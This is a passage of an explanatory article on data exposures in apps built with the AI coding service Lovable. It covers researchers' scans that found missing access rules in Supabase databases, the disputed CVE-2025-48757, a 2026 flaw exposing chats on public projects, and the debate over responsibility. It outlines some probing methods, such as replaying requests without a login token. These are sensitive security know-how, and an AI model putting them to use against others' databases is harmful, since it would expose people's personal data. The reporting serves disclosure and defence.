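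The next day Palmer and a colleague at Replit, Kody Low, tested whether other sites had the same flaw. Their script visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's online showcase, recorded each page's requests to outside services, and repeated those requests asking for all the data. This worked at 303 endpoints (addresses where a server answers requests) in 170 projects, or 10.3 percent of those tested. Some endpoints returned names, phone numbers and payment details. Others returned apps' keys for paid services such as Google's Gemini. A thief could use these keys to run up charges on the owner's account. Lovable's own database for the showcase also lacked RLS, which is how the two got their list of projects.

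The true share could be higher or lower than 10.3 percent. The script looked only at home pages and never logged in, so it missed anything that an app shows only to its members. It may also have picked up tables that are meant to be public, such as a shop's list of products, but that can't explain the tables of users and transactions.

Replit stood to gain from a competitor's embarrassment, and Palmer named his employer in his emails to Lovable. But others could repeat the test, and an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same weakness in April. The engineer collected home addresses, personal debts and API keys from several sites that Lovable recommended in 47 minutes, according to Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*.

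| Date in 2025 | Finding or report | Lovable's response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Palmer reports the Linkable flaw on X | Denies a problem, then deletes its posts and the site, which later returns |
| 21 March | Palmer emails the results of the scan | Confirms receipt on 24 March but doesn't answer further |
| 14 April | The Palantir engineer posts the same weakness; Palmer and Low give 45 days' notice of publication | Releases a security scan on 24 April |
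| 29 May | Palmer and Low publish the flaw as CVE-2025-48757 | Says its security is "not yet where we want to be" and disputes the entry |

Palmer objected that the April scan checked only whether a table had any RLS rule, not whether the rule worked. A salon app that let every logged-in customer read every phone number would have passed.

Linkable soon provided an example. By 24 May it was a paid site that a Lovable employee maintained, and it seemed to have rules for logged-in users. But when Palmer removed the login token from a request, in effect logging out, the rules no longer applied and the database returned everything. He could also add records, and gave himself one marked "paid" without paying.

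*CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, describes a flaw that lets attackers read and write data without logging in. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a page from a security company that tracks such entries, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. NVD has not published its own score. It marks the entry as disputed and cites Lovable's argument that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application".

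In April, Lovable had announced on X that sites built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it also suggested that a person should review the security of apps with sensitive data. Albergotti considered this a worse mistake than the vulnerability, because Lovable was promising security while leaving customers to provide it. Osika publicly replied to Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, that Lovable had overtaken Replit both in usage and in "making vibe coding secure". His reply did not address Palmer and Low's findings.

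### Customers' apps in 2026

In February 2026 the security researcher Taimur Khan reported 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education app that Lovable had showcased. According to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware ridden apps*, the app exposed more than 18,000 user records, including those of teachers and students. Anyone could also delete accounts, change credit balances and send bulk emails. These are failures of access control, not malware as the headline suggests. Lovable responded, according to the headline, that users should take more care.

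One app can't show how common such failures are, but in early November the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field published a much larger study, done with the German newspaper Handelsblatt. The researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from between December 2025 and September 2026, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives the main counts. The last row of the table comes from Ganglani's *Lovable AI Data Leak* (2026).

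| Lovable projects | Number | Share of those using Supabase |
|---|---|---|
| Used Supabase | 34,545 | 100% |
| Returned database rows on loading, without a login | 24,664 | 71% |
| Those rows included email addresses | 7,403 | 21% |
| A classifier flagged the data as sensitive | about 4,000 | about 12% |

The 71 percent is not a rate of leaks, because some of the data is meant to be public. A restaurant's site has to fetch its menu from the database before anyone logs in, and a blog has to fetch its posts. Even an email address may be a business's public contact or test data, as Crissy Field's report acknowledges. The figure of 4,000 apps is probably closest to what most people would call a leak, although it depends on a classifier that the researchers set to a confidence of 85 percent. Ganglani describes these apps as 15.9 percent of all Lovable apps that use Supabase, but the percentage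 fits only the 24,664 that returned rows.

The worst examples in KIberblick are unambiguous and include more than 200,000 chat messages and 80,000 profiles from a forum, over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that a company had sent to its customers. The researchers used the key that every visitor's browser receives and made only read requests. They did not download whole databases, so these collections may be larger than the counts given here.

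The 2026 percentages and the 10.3 percent from 2025 are not evidence that Lovable's apps became less secure, because the studies measured different things. Palmer and Low took showcased projects, whether or not they used Supabase, and counted those that returned a whole table when the script altered a request. Crissy Field took only projects that used Supabase and counted those that returned any rows. Its sample includes only sites that Common Crawl had archived, so it does not represent all Lovable apps either.

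The study also left out apps on Lovable's built-in backend, which arrived in late 2025 and is now turned on by default. Ganglani infers that the real number of leaking apps must be higher. That is likely, but without those apps the study can't show whether the built-in backend is any safer than a separate Supabase account.

Handelsblatt had received the first indications in August and put them to Lovable, which replied that the problem affected the whole industry. The newspaper also reported that data thieves could have exploited the weakness for at least a year, but this doesn't establish that anyone did. Crissy Field sells security reviews, so it benefits from the attention, as Replit did in 2025.

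### The chats on public projects

The flaw in Lovable's own platform was broken object-level authorization. A server that stores many people's data has to check that a user has logged in and that the user may see the requested item. A server with this flaw makes only the first check. If a salon app has the flaw and Amina's appointment is number 117, she can log in, request number 118, and read Björn's appointment.

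On 20 April 2026 a researcher who posts on X as "impulsive" disclosed that Lovable's platform gave outsiders access to other people's projects. According to a news report on Infinity Compliance's site, the researcher described opening another developer's active project and reaching its source code, database credentials, customer records and chats with the agent. He had first reported the problem to Lovable in early March, more than six weeks earlier.

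Lovable has confirmed that outsiders could read the code and chats of projects set to "public". The claim about credentials and customer records rests on the researcher's account of one project. It is plausible, because developers sometimes leave database credentials in their code, and anyone who finds them may be able to read the data. But the account isn't evidence that outsiders took customer records from many projects or that anyone used the flaw to do harm. Access to the chats alone could be damaging, since a salon owner might paste in a customer list for the agent to import.

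In its first statement, Lovable acknowledged concerns about who could see the chats and code of public projects but said, "We did not suffer a data breach." It blamed unclear documentation of what "public" meant. Lovable said that chats on public projects "used to be visible" but no longer were, and that showing the code was intentional.

A second statement apologised for the first and gave a fuller history. Lovable explained that in its early days it had copied GitHub, where anyone can explore a public project. Many users thought "public" meant only that other people could visit the finished app. Users on the free plan could not make projects private until May 2025. In December 2025 Lovable made projects private by default for everyone and changed its servers so that nobody outside a public project could read that project's chats. In February 2026 its engineers accidentally reversed that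 protection while combining permission systems.

Reports of the problem reached Lovable's vulnerability disclosure programme, which it runs through the company HackerOne. HackerOne's reviewers closed the reports without passing them on because they thought the chats were supposed to be visible. That had been true until a few months earlier, so the reviewers may have been working from outdated guidance. More than half of the time between the chats reopening and the public disclosure came after the researcher's report, even if the chats reopened as early as 1 February. Lovable says it made the chats private again as soon as it learned of the problem.

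The second statement makes the first look misleading. The code was visible by design, as Lovable had said, and outsiders could read the chats without breaking in. But Lovable had already decided to keep those chats private, and its own change undid that decision. Better documentation would not have helped users who relied on the December protection. The company admitted that pointing to the documentation "was not enough" and thanked the researchers.

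### Who should carry the responsibility?

Lovable was clearly responsible for the April exposure, because the mistake was on its servers and customers could do nothing about it except make their projects private. Responsibility for flaws in customers' apps is harder to assign, because the customer, Lovable and Supabase each control part of what can go wrong.

Lovable is right that the problem goes beyond its customers. In September 2026 the security company UpGuard published a study of about 300,000 websites that appeared to use Supabase, regardless of the tool used to build them. Antipov (2026) describes the method in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*. The researchers took the database's address and public key from the code that each site sends to browsers, then requested a table called "users". If no such table existed, the error message sometimes contained the name of another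 table that they could read.

This gave them 16,326 readable databases, on about 5 percent of the sites. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page from a company that sells similar checks, puts the number with personal data at 9,104. UpGuard mostly judged this from table and field names, but looked inside a few databases to confirm that the data was real. One, from a service for creators of adult content, held more than 100,000 private messages and records on 65,467 users, including details from identity documents. Another, from a service for people moving to Canada, stored 884 passwords in plain text.

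Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that UpGuard blames the exposed databases on apps designed by AI coding agents. The number of exposed databases shows that the weakness is common among Supabase sites, but it can't establish how many of these mistakes programmers would have made without AI.

Similar exposures occur on Lovable's competitors, including Replit, whose employees had exposed this kind of problem at Lovable. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that the Israeli security firm Red Access found about 5,000 publicly accessible files and apps with sensitive company data, made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 or the web host Netlify. Some of these tools made apps public by default.

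Supabase has changed one of the defaults behind these exposures. Browsers could previously query any new table, so its data was open unless someone turned on RLS. Now someone has to grant access first. Supabase began introducing this for new projects on 30 May 2026 and extended it to existing projects on 30 October. The change makes it harder to expose a table by accident. But an agent has to grant access to any table that the app queries from the browser, and it can still write a rule that lets in too many people. Existing tables keep their old permissions, so the change does not close any of the databases that UpGuard found.

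Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the security company SentinelOne, would prefer that browsers not query databases at all. Instead, the app's own server would decide what each person may see, fetch it and send only that. Stamos told Albergotti that direct access can be safe, but that the odds of getting it right are "extremely low". Lovable's newer projects have a server part, which makes Stamos's preferred design easier to adopt. That design protects the data only if the database also refuses direct requests from browsers.

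Lovable now runs a quick scan whenever an owner publishes an app, including a check for missing access rules. A more thorough deep scan runs only when the owner starts it, and KIberblick notes Lovable's own warning that the scans can't guarantee complete security. The quick scan is an improvement on having no check before publication, but it doesn't help with old apps that nobody publishes again. Owners who don't know what an access rule is also seem unlikely to look for the deep scan.

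Lovable's documentation still makes users responsible for ensuring that an app is secure enough for its purpose. This is harder to defend because users don't design the database, and Supabase's *Customer Stories* points out that they never ask for one. It is unreasonable to expect a salon owner to find a faulty rule in a database table, particularly when Lovable advertises to people who can't code.

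Lovable can't do everything by itself, though, because it may not have been told whether a table is meant to be public. The fairest arrangement is probably for the owner to say in ordinary language who should see what, and for Lovable to write the rules. Lovable could then test them by trying to read the data as a stranger, and then as another customer. Palmer and Low ran a crude version of the first test on 1,645 sites within about a day, so such testing should be practical.

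Albergotti proposed dividing responsibility differently. Companies such as Lovable would run apps inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a flaw can do, and users would become liable once they took an app outside it to start a business. This would make legal liability clear, but most of Lovable's users hope to earn money from what they build. Many would soon leave the sandbox and become responsible for their customers' data without having learned how to protect it.

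Osika answered security critics in September 2026 by saying "We're way past vibes", Constantin reported. UpGuard's study came out about a week later, and Crissy Field's followed in November.

Owners of leaking apps may also have legal duties. KIberblick points out that EU data protection law may require an organisation to report an exposure of personal data within 72 hours of discovering it. Owners can't report or fix a leak they don't know about. Palmer urged Lovable in May 2025 to notify its users, which Lovable can do more easily than any outside researcher because it knows which account each project belongs to.
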